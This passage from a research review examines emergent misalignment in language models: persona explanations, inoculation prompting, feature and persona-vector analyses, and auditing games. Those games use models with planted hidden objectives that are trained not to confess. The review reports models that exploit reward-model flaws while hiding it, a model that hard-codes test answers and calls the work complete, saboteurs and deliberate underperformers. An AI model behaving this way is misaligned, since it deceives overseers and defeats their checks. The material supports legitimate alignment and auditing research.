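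The rate also depends on the prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) diluted the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 25% when the system prompt told it to write its answers as Python strings. The prompt also matters for the control, in which users ask for insecure code. GPT-4.1 trained on this version was significantly misaligned when the test prompts resembled the training prompts, even though the original control had removed the misalignment on the standard questions.

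An entry for this behavior can list a rate for each kind of prompt, but it doesn't explain why the user's request matters. An explanation by task would classify the insecure code as programming and leave the bank robbery unexplained. A goal of harming users would explain both, but a model with that goal should pursue it fairly consistently, and four out of five answers to the selected questions were not misaligned.

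### What the training data suggest about the Assistant

The persona account does explain the control. *The persona selection model* treats each training answer as evidence about the Assistant's character. On this view, adding security holes that nobody requested is evidence of malice, while writing the same code for a security course is evidence only of helpfulness. Similarly, a child praised for bullying learns to bully, while a child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act.

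Developers have turned this idea into a training technique called inoculation prompting. If some training examples show bad behavior, developers change the prompts so that the behavior looks acceptable, for instance by stating that cheating is allowed on a coding task. The behavior is then no longer evidence of a bad character. Anthropic has used the technique in training its production models.

Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation prompting can hide the misalignment instead of preventing it. On three datasets, inoculated models behaved well on standard questions, but the inoculation prompt itself triggered broad misalignment, as did innocent prompts with a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker when the model trained on its own answers or when the data included reasoning. They suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which appear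 only in certain contexts. Personas don't easily explain the triggers with the opposite meaning, though, because those should suggest a different character. The model seems to react to the form of the prompt as well as to what it implies about the Assistant.

If the effects of bad training examples spread through a character, the effects of good ones should too. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) tested this on a model with no safety training. Fine-tuning on two kinds of safety problem, harassment and illegal activity, also made the model safer on kinds it had not been trained on. But the researchers trained versions of the model on different ethical outlooks, and some spread much better than others.

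Nadaf's experiment is the strongest causal evidence for the persona account. Nadaf had the open model Qwen2.5-14B read identical answers after two different system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. Because the answers were the same, any difference in the activations on them reflected who was supposed to be speaking. The differences for four unrelated subjects shared a small set of directions, all present before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these directions from its activations. The model gave misaligned answers 0% of the time, compared with 27.7% without the removal and 27.5% when Nadaf removed the same number of random directions. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

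There are two reasons for caution besides the reliance on one model. First, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was training on, so it may have lost the ability to act as a bad adviser. Second, Betley's control did not replicate, since fine-tuning this model on insecure code gave misalignment rates of 1.8% to 5.2%, while the same code requested for a security course gave 4.5% to 8.0%. Nadaf did find the expected contrast at the first training step, where insecure code pushed the model toward misaligned answers slightly more than the same code with the innocent request did.

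### Is it one evil character?

Several studies from 2026 dispute the idea that fine-tuning switches a model to a general evil persona. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) took 822 prompts from real conversations and measured, before fine-tuning, how far each one's activation was from the average activation of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the prompts closest to the training data drew the most harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern, with correlations ranging from −0.66 to +0.69.

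This is good evidence against a complete change of character. It is weaker evidence against the persona account in general, because an instruction to be evil applies to every question, while the training examples all come from one kind of conversation. A model could draw on its knowledge of evil characters in both cases and still apply it more widely when instructed to be evil.

Li and colleagues also compared the directions along which fine-tuning shifts a model toward misalignment. In the open model Olmo, the direction from bad medical advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the direction from bad financial advice, but −0.04 with the direction from insecure code. Subtracting the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%. Beckmann and Butlin based their case for a distinct "evil" region partly on the similarity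 between models trained on bad medical advice and models trained on extreme sports. Both datasets consist of advice, so the similarity may not extend to other kinds of training data.

The models' self-descriptions don't fit a single character either. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets, then showed each version descriptions of an aligned AI and a misaligned one and asked which it resembled.

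| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical or sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The persona account could still explain the models in the last three rows if they enact a malicious character who lies about being malicious. This is possible, but the account would then be consistent with either answer, so it could not predict which one a model will give.

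Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that fine-tuning also damages a model's general ability to play characters. They had GPT-4o answer moral questions on a scale from 0 to 5 while playing 100 different people. It gave one of the two extreme answers 19% of the time before fine-tuning and 73% after training on insecure code. The characters' answers also became less consistent across repeats of the same question. Training on secure code had similar but smaller effects, with 48% extreme answers, so part of the damage comes from fine-tuning in general. If they are right, the characters themselves change, and knowing which one the Assistant now resembles is not enough to explain its behavior.

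### How a comparison found the toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o by combining two units, features and differences between models. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and worked in four steps:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment, and record how much each feature's average strength changes.
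2. Keep the 1,000 features that increased most.
3. Steer the original model with each of these, and keep the ten that produce the most misalignment without making too many answers incoherent.
4. Read the texts on which these ten are most active.

Wang and colleagues named the feature with the strongest effect the "toxic persona" feature. It was active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to defeat a model's safeguards by giving it a persona. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm.

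The comparison reduced 2.1 million candidates to 1,000, but nine other features had increased more than the toxic persona feature, so identifying it required steering. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) confirmed in four open models that the size of a feature's change did not predict how much misalignment it caused. They used labels to choose 126 features from lists of the most changed ones, and 25 of these caused misalignment when amplified. Features chosen at random from the same lists almost never did, so the labels helped to find features that cause misalignment.

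The strongest feature in Vetter and colleagues' study, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Different features produced different kinds of misalignment. In Gemma 2 9B, one led to fantasies of being worshipped, another to rigid rules about gender, and a third to calls for mass mobilization. Fine-tuning also weakened features for the model's identity as an assistant. Amplifying one of these in the Llama model trained on bad medical advice cut its misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%.

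Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found many about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these texts produced almost no misalignment unless it also made the model incoherent, even when a language model had first edited the texts into answers to a user's question. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material produced up to 10.4% misalignment. The persona account can explain why a web page about a villain provides little evidence about the Assistant, but not why the edited answers failed too. Something about the style of model-written answers seems to matter.

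### Do persona vectors reduce to features?

Evidence on persona vectors complicates the idea, which the toxic persona feature might suggest, that a persona is just one feature. Persona vectors are the directions researchers get by contrasting a model's activations when it shows a trait with its activations when it doesn't.

Chen and colleagues broke down the vector for "evil" into dictionary features. *The persona selection model* lists psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories among these features. This suggests that the trait combines narrower concepts the network learned in pre-training.

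Jiralerspong and Bricken compared three persona vectors from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with all 131,072 features in their crosscoder, a dictionary trained on Llama and Qwen together. The closest feature to each vector had a cosine similarity of 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for "evil" and 0.26 for hallucination. The best match among random directions would be only about 0.07, but none of these features is close to being the same as the persona vector it matches.

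These results are compatible because a sum can look quite different from each of its parts. If a vector is an equal mixture of n features at right angles to one another, its similarity to each of them is

1/√n.

This is 0.58 for three features and 0.35 for eight, which is also the figure for "evil". The "evil" vector could therefore consist entirely of dictionary features even though its best match is only 0.35.

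However, the similarity figures don't prove that the persona vector reduces to a few features. A similarity of 0.35 means that the closest feature accounts for 0.35², or about 12%, of the vector's squared length. The other 88% could come from more features or from something the dictionary lacks. Chen and colleagues' breakdown doesn't prove it either, because a dictionary with far more directions than dimensions can rebuild almost any vector if it uses enough of them. A reduction is convincing only if a few features reproduce the persona vector's effects.

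Jiralerspong and Bricken's next experiment comes closer to showing this. They took the shared features most similar to Llama's sycophancy vector, looked up the corresponding directions in Qwen, and averaged them, giving more weight to the closer matches. Steering Qwen with this average made it sycophantic in much the same way as the original vector had made Llama. A group of features had therefore transferred the trait between models, although no single feature matched it well. They ran this test to check their crosscoder and judged the similarity from the models' replies, so it doesn't show how much of the vector the features captured.

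Whether a character gets one entry or several may also depend on the dictionary's size. The GPT-4o dictionary was 16 times as large as the crosscoder, and larger dictionaries have more room for compounds such as "blue square". Size can't be the whole explanation, because Vetter and colleagues found single features with strong effects in dictionaries of about 131,000 and 262,000 entries.

Even a perfect breakdown of "evil" into directions would capture only part of the persona account. It would not explain why training on insecure code strengthens those directions much more when the user wants working code than when the user asks for insecure code. The persona account explains the difference by what each answer implies about the Assistant.

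Features distinguish kinds of misbehavior that the word "evil" groups together. Wang and colleagues found that amplifying the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making more factual errors, while amplifying one of the sarcasm features did increase factual errors. Amplifying a single feature never reproduced a fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehavior. The overall rate of misalignment therefore can't replace a description of the features, because two models with the same rate can have different features behind it.

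Comparing two models narrows the search for a cause, but the difference between them is not a separate kind of cause. Describing what changed requires another unit. Wang and colleagues used features, but they could have used a persona vector or a list of behaviors.

### What each account predicts

Suppose an engineer plans to fine-tune the coding agent on thousands of repairs in which it rewrites the test instead of fixing the function. The engineer can't use the behavioral account to predict the effect until someone has measured a similar model. After that, the account gives the most direct estimate of how often users will get a harmful answer, provided their prompts resemble those in the evaluation.

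With the persona account, we can predict the outcome before training starts. As with the corner-cutting Assistant described earlier, the dishonesty should spread beyond coding unless the users asked for the tests to be rewritten. Even if they did, Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that the dishonesty could appear on prompts that resemble the training examples.

Features let the engineer predict the kind of misbehavior and what would suppress it. In Wang and colleagues' models, stronger activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction went with more absurd answers. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while measured misalignment was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

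If comparing the agent before and after training shows that little has changed, we would expect a little more training to undo the change. A few hundred correct examples did restore good behavior in GPT-4o on the usual tests. But when Dubiński and colleagues tried 10,000 examples of helpful conversation, the misalignment still returned on prompts with cues from the insecure code, so the engineer would have to compare the models on such prompts too.

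Unlike these accounts, Li and colleagues' distance measure predicts which individual questions will get bad answers, without naming a behavior, a character or a feature. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterward. By the distance measure, the engineer should expect bad answers to be most likely on requests that the original agent already represents much like a repair job.

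## Which units help people predict a model and find hidden faults

An engineer could choose between these accounts by asking which is most useful. Someone responsible for a model mostly needs to find unreported faults and predict what the model will do in new situations. Researchers have tested fault-finding much more than prediction.

### The auditing game

Fault-finding methods are hard to test on an ordinary model because nobody has a complete list of its faults. An auditing game avoids this problem. One team trains a model to have a hidden fault, and other teams try to identify the fault without being told what it is.

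*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes the best-known game, which Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic ran in 2025. The target was the chocolate-loving Claude model described earlier, which exploits flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, it was first trained on invented documents about 52 such flaws, including that reward models supposedly give lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of the flaws and to hide that it was doing so. To win, a team had to do more than list odd behaviors; it had to discover the goal behind them, which was to get high scores from reward models.

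Three of the four teams won. They could examine the model's weights and training data, while the losing team could only talk to the model.

The winners had several tools, so their success doesn't show which one mattered. Anthropic researchers later replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can play the game any number of times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent won 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning.

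The dictionary features may also have worked partly as a search engine. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, these agents could win with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) whose training data included the invented documents, but failed with one whose training data did not. A natural fault may have no documents that describe it.

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore set up a harder version to test natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in prose. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text without the invented documents, and gave agents different sets of tools. Without access to the training data, agents with the NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, and agents without it won less than 3%. The SAE's features pointed only to single habits, while the NLA's descriptions connected the habits to the biases of reward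 models. However, the NLA didn't help agents find significantly more of the habits.

This is a clear advantage on a difficult task, though at least 85% of these audits failed. The NLA also started as a copy of the model under audit, so it already contained some information from the invented documents. An auditor could also start an NLA as a copy of a real model, but the result doesn't show that an NLA can reveal a goal that the model's training data never described.

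Searching the training data remained a strong alternative. Agents that could search only the pre-training text often found the invented documents almost immediately, and the NLA did not help them further. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse, because they expected to find the cause there and mostly searched that data instead of the pre-training text.

### Fifty-six models with planted faults

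One planted fault can't show whether a tool works in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 faults, such as constant flattery, invented citations or a secret preference for Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the fault.

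| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the fault |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools get the model to write something other than an ordinary reply. In text completion, the model continues plain text without chat formatting. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the agent supplies the first words of the model's answer. For each tool, a second model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the tools did no better than ordinary chat.

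User sampling worked well on a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When prompted to write the user's messages, the model produced messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated such users and found the fault in 29 of 32 audits across two versions of the model.

None of this requires looking inside the network. But conversation isn't always enough. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another game in which auditors without access to the models' internals couldn't identify the ones that deliberately underperformed.

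Tools that read or change activations helped most with models that had learned their fault from documents about it and had weaker training against confessing. On these models, five such tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with stronger training against confessing, they averaged 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat alone. Dictionary features gave little benefit on any type of model.

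Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to expose the faults by steering the models toward four personas, including a pirate and a cartoonish villain. This worked less well than other kinds of steering, so they left it out of the main tests. The result is only weak evidence against personas as a unit, because none of the four matched a planted fault. A persona might still be a good description of a fault that someone has found by other means.

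An agent can also fail to use the right evidence when a tool supplies it. One model cheated much like the coding agent that rewrote a test. When it couldn't solve a programming problem, it wrote the expected test answers into its code and presented this as a complete solution. The SAE found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents using it asked general questions about puzzles and coding and didn't check for this kind of cheating. Claude Haiku 4.5 is far less capable than the best models of late 2026, which might use the same evidence better.

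*AuditBench* also gives the agent ten guesses and doesn't penalize wrong ones, whereas a real auditor has to avoid false accusations. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The saboteurs weren't trained to hide what they were doing, and five models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

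### Detecting what someone has already named

After naming a fault, an auditor needs to detect it in new conversations. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether dictionary features could do this better than ordinary linear probes. Both methods had to recognize harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. Some requests included a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and the researchers used different jailbreaks for training and testing. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous prompt contained.

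The ordinary probe, trained on the model's original activations, was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe built from about 20 dictionary features fit the training examples but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks, although using so few features should have given it less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data. A single feature couldn't fit even the training examples. An ordinary probe trained on the SAE's reconstructed activations also did worse than one trained on the originals, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

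Other comparisons gave similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that SAE probes occasionally did best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods didn't consistently improve the results. Smith and colleagues also cite *AxBench* (2025), in which Wu and colleagues found that prompting a model worked better than steering it with dictionary features.

These tests all start with a concept someone has already labeled, which suits a probe. In an online exchange about the DeepMind results, Samuel Marks argued that even a perfect dictionary might not beat an ordinary probe at this task. A DeepMind researcher agreed that SAEs remained promising for finding unknown problems, but said that such a large gap was still evidence against them. If harmful intent is one of the model's own concepts, a good dictionary should contain something close to it.

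Marks, however, attributed only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to discovery, and thought more of the value lay in cases where nobody can collect the labeled examples needed for a probe. For example, it may be hard to distinguish a model that states its own beliefs from one that states the user's, because both give the same answer whenever those beliefs agree. Another participant doubted that such cases would arise often if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

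The evidence that dictionary features help people discover faults is mixed. They helped Smith and colleagues notice that formatting differences in their data, such as a closing bracket, revealed the answer. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods can find this kind of problem too. In one *AuditBench* case, the fault was skepticism about AI regulation. Agents found it in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with dictionary features. They found it in 14 with activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, and in 15 with prefilling and generated prompts.

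*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar challenge for NLAs. It examines four discoveries from the NLA research, including the training error that made Claude answer English prompts in Russian. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behavior alone. However, the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes and may have unintentionally included helpful details. An NLA could also help people choose between several plausible guesses.

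### Scoring an explanation by prediction

One participant in the exchange about the DeepMind results suggested a different test of dictionaries, which was to use them to predict the model's behavior, such as whether it would refuse a request. Researchers call this kind of test simulatability. A reader receives an explanation, predicts what the system will do, and gets a score relative to a reader without the explanation:

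uplift = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses this formula with trained language models as the readers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the task. In forward simulation, the reader sees an input with its explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the reader also sees the original output and predicts what will happen when the input changes.

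Suppose the coding agent edits the test in 50 of 200 new repair jobs. A reader who always predicts an honest repair will be right about 150 jobs, or 75%. The entry "edits the test in 25% of repair jobs" is accurate, but its uplift is zero, because an honest repair is still the best guess for every job. If a reader given another entry, which describes when the agent edits tests, gets 180 jobs right, that entry's uplift is 15 percentage points. The rate would be more useful if readers were asked how many of the 200 jobs would involve an edited test. The choice of questions therefore affects which unit appears most useful.

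In the most relevant experiment, Karvonen and colleagues had AI agents look for surprising behavior in real conversations and then edit the prompts to find its cause. In one conversation, Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain a script with a random-number function. In 26 of 30 answers, it gave the function's output range as 2 to 9 in a case where the true range was 2 to 11. After an agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in 1 of 30 answers.

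Results like this provided thousands of prediction questions with known answers. Each reader, an instance of Claude Opus 4.8, saw a conversation and a proposed edit and judged whether the edit would change the behavior. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the behavior's rate by at least 50 percentage points and no if the change was 15 points or less. Some readers could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times.

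None of the three tools improved on reading the conversation alone, for either model studied. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as readers. It also held after Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool.

The tools usually mentioned both the cause and the behavior, but not the connection between them. The NLA's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior. This is strong evidence against using the current tools on their own to predict the effect of an edit. It is weaker evidence about directions that are useful mainly for steering, because the researchers didn't let readers change the prompt or the activations. Changing them would have come close to running the experiment the readers were supposed to predict.

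A model's explanations of its own answers have done better. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that they helped readers predict the model's behavior in seven subject areas, and that models' self-knowledge gave them an advantage. Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of a similar advantage when they trained two small models to predict the effects of edits. Each model learned to predict the other's behavior as well as the other learned to predict its own.

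Researchers have trained models to explain their own behavior in free text. On new cases, the explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones with confident claims that were often wrong. An explanation's score therefore depends on who reads it. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that a language model acting as the reader may make its predictions without using the explanation, so results with such readers may not apply to people. Some studies also tested human readers, including *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026).

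These studies all concern explanations of particular answers, and there is hardly any comparable evidence for global explanations. No published study seems to have compared how well readers predict the same model from behavior rates, a persona description and a feature list. A fair comparison would need explanations of similar length and new situations chosen by someone who hadn't seen the explanations. For the coding agent, one of these situations could be the locked test file.

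### Planted faults may be too easy to find

The prediction experiment seems to contradict the auditing games, in which some of the same tools helped. Karvonen and colleagues think the results differ because the faults in the auditing games were planted. Narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that appear even when the model processes unrelated text, so an auditor studying a model that keeps a secret word can look for an active concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural fault is often an ordinary part of the conversation, such as the name "max", so it doesn't stand out.

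The training method also affects how easy a fault is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, the success of activation oracles, steering and two methods for translating activations into words at finding the quirks varied widely with the training method.

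The most realistic method mixed the quirk into the data for a late stage of the model's normal training, and it often made the quirk harder to find. Training a fresh model to imitate one with the quirk usually made finding it much harder still. SAEs gave so little valid information that the researchers left them out of their main results. All the models had only about a billion parameters, so the pattern may differ in larger ones. *How to train your model organism* (2026) also reports a correlation between how realistic such models are and how easily auditors can investigate them, but doesn't establish causation.

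*AuditBench* shows the same problem in larger models. Averaged over all tools, agents found 51.3% of the faults in the easiest type of model and 22.2% in the hardest. In the hardest type, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which type most resembles a model whose fault arose naturally.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found a fault they hadn't planted. A language model checked 11,060 audit transcripts for unplanned behavior and found that, in about 20% of them, the model under audit had continued past the end of its reply and written a message from the user. It did this because of a mistake in its training data, where an average of 11% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's answer. Reading transcripts was enough to find this fault, but the fault was unusually easy to see.

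### The access each unit requires

Not every auditor can use all the tools compared above. Anyone who can talk to a model can measure its behaviors and infer goals or a persona from what it does. Dictionary features, persona vectors and NLAs require access to its activations, and comparing activations between two models requires access to both. Searching the training data usually requires the developer's cooperation.

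The main stage of training an NLA for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, while Karvonen and colleagues paid one or two dollars for each investigation that edited prompts. For an auditor who can run a model freely, editing the prompt is usually the better way to test a suspected cause. It is much less useful for finding out whether a model secretly recognizes a test, because no single edit cleanly removes the model's suspicion that it is being tested.

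Text completion, the most successful tool in *AuditBench*, works without access to the model's activations, but the user must control the exact text the model receives. An ordinary chat window adds its own formatting, so the public may not be able to use the tool on a commercial model.
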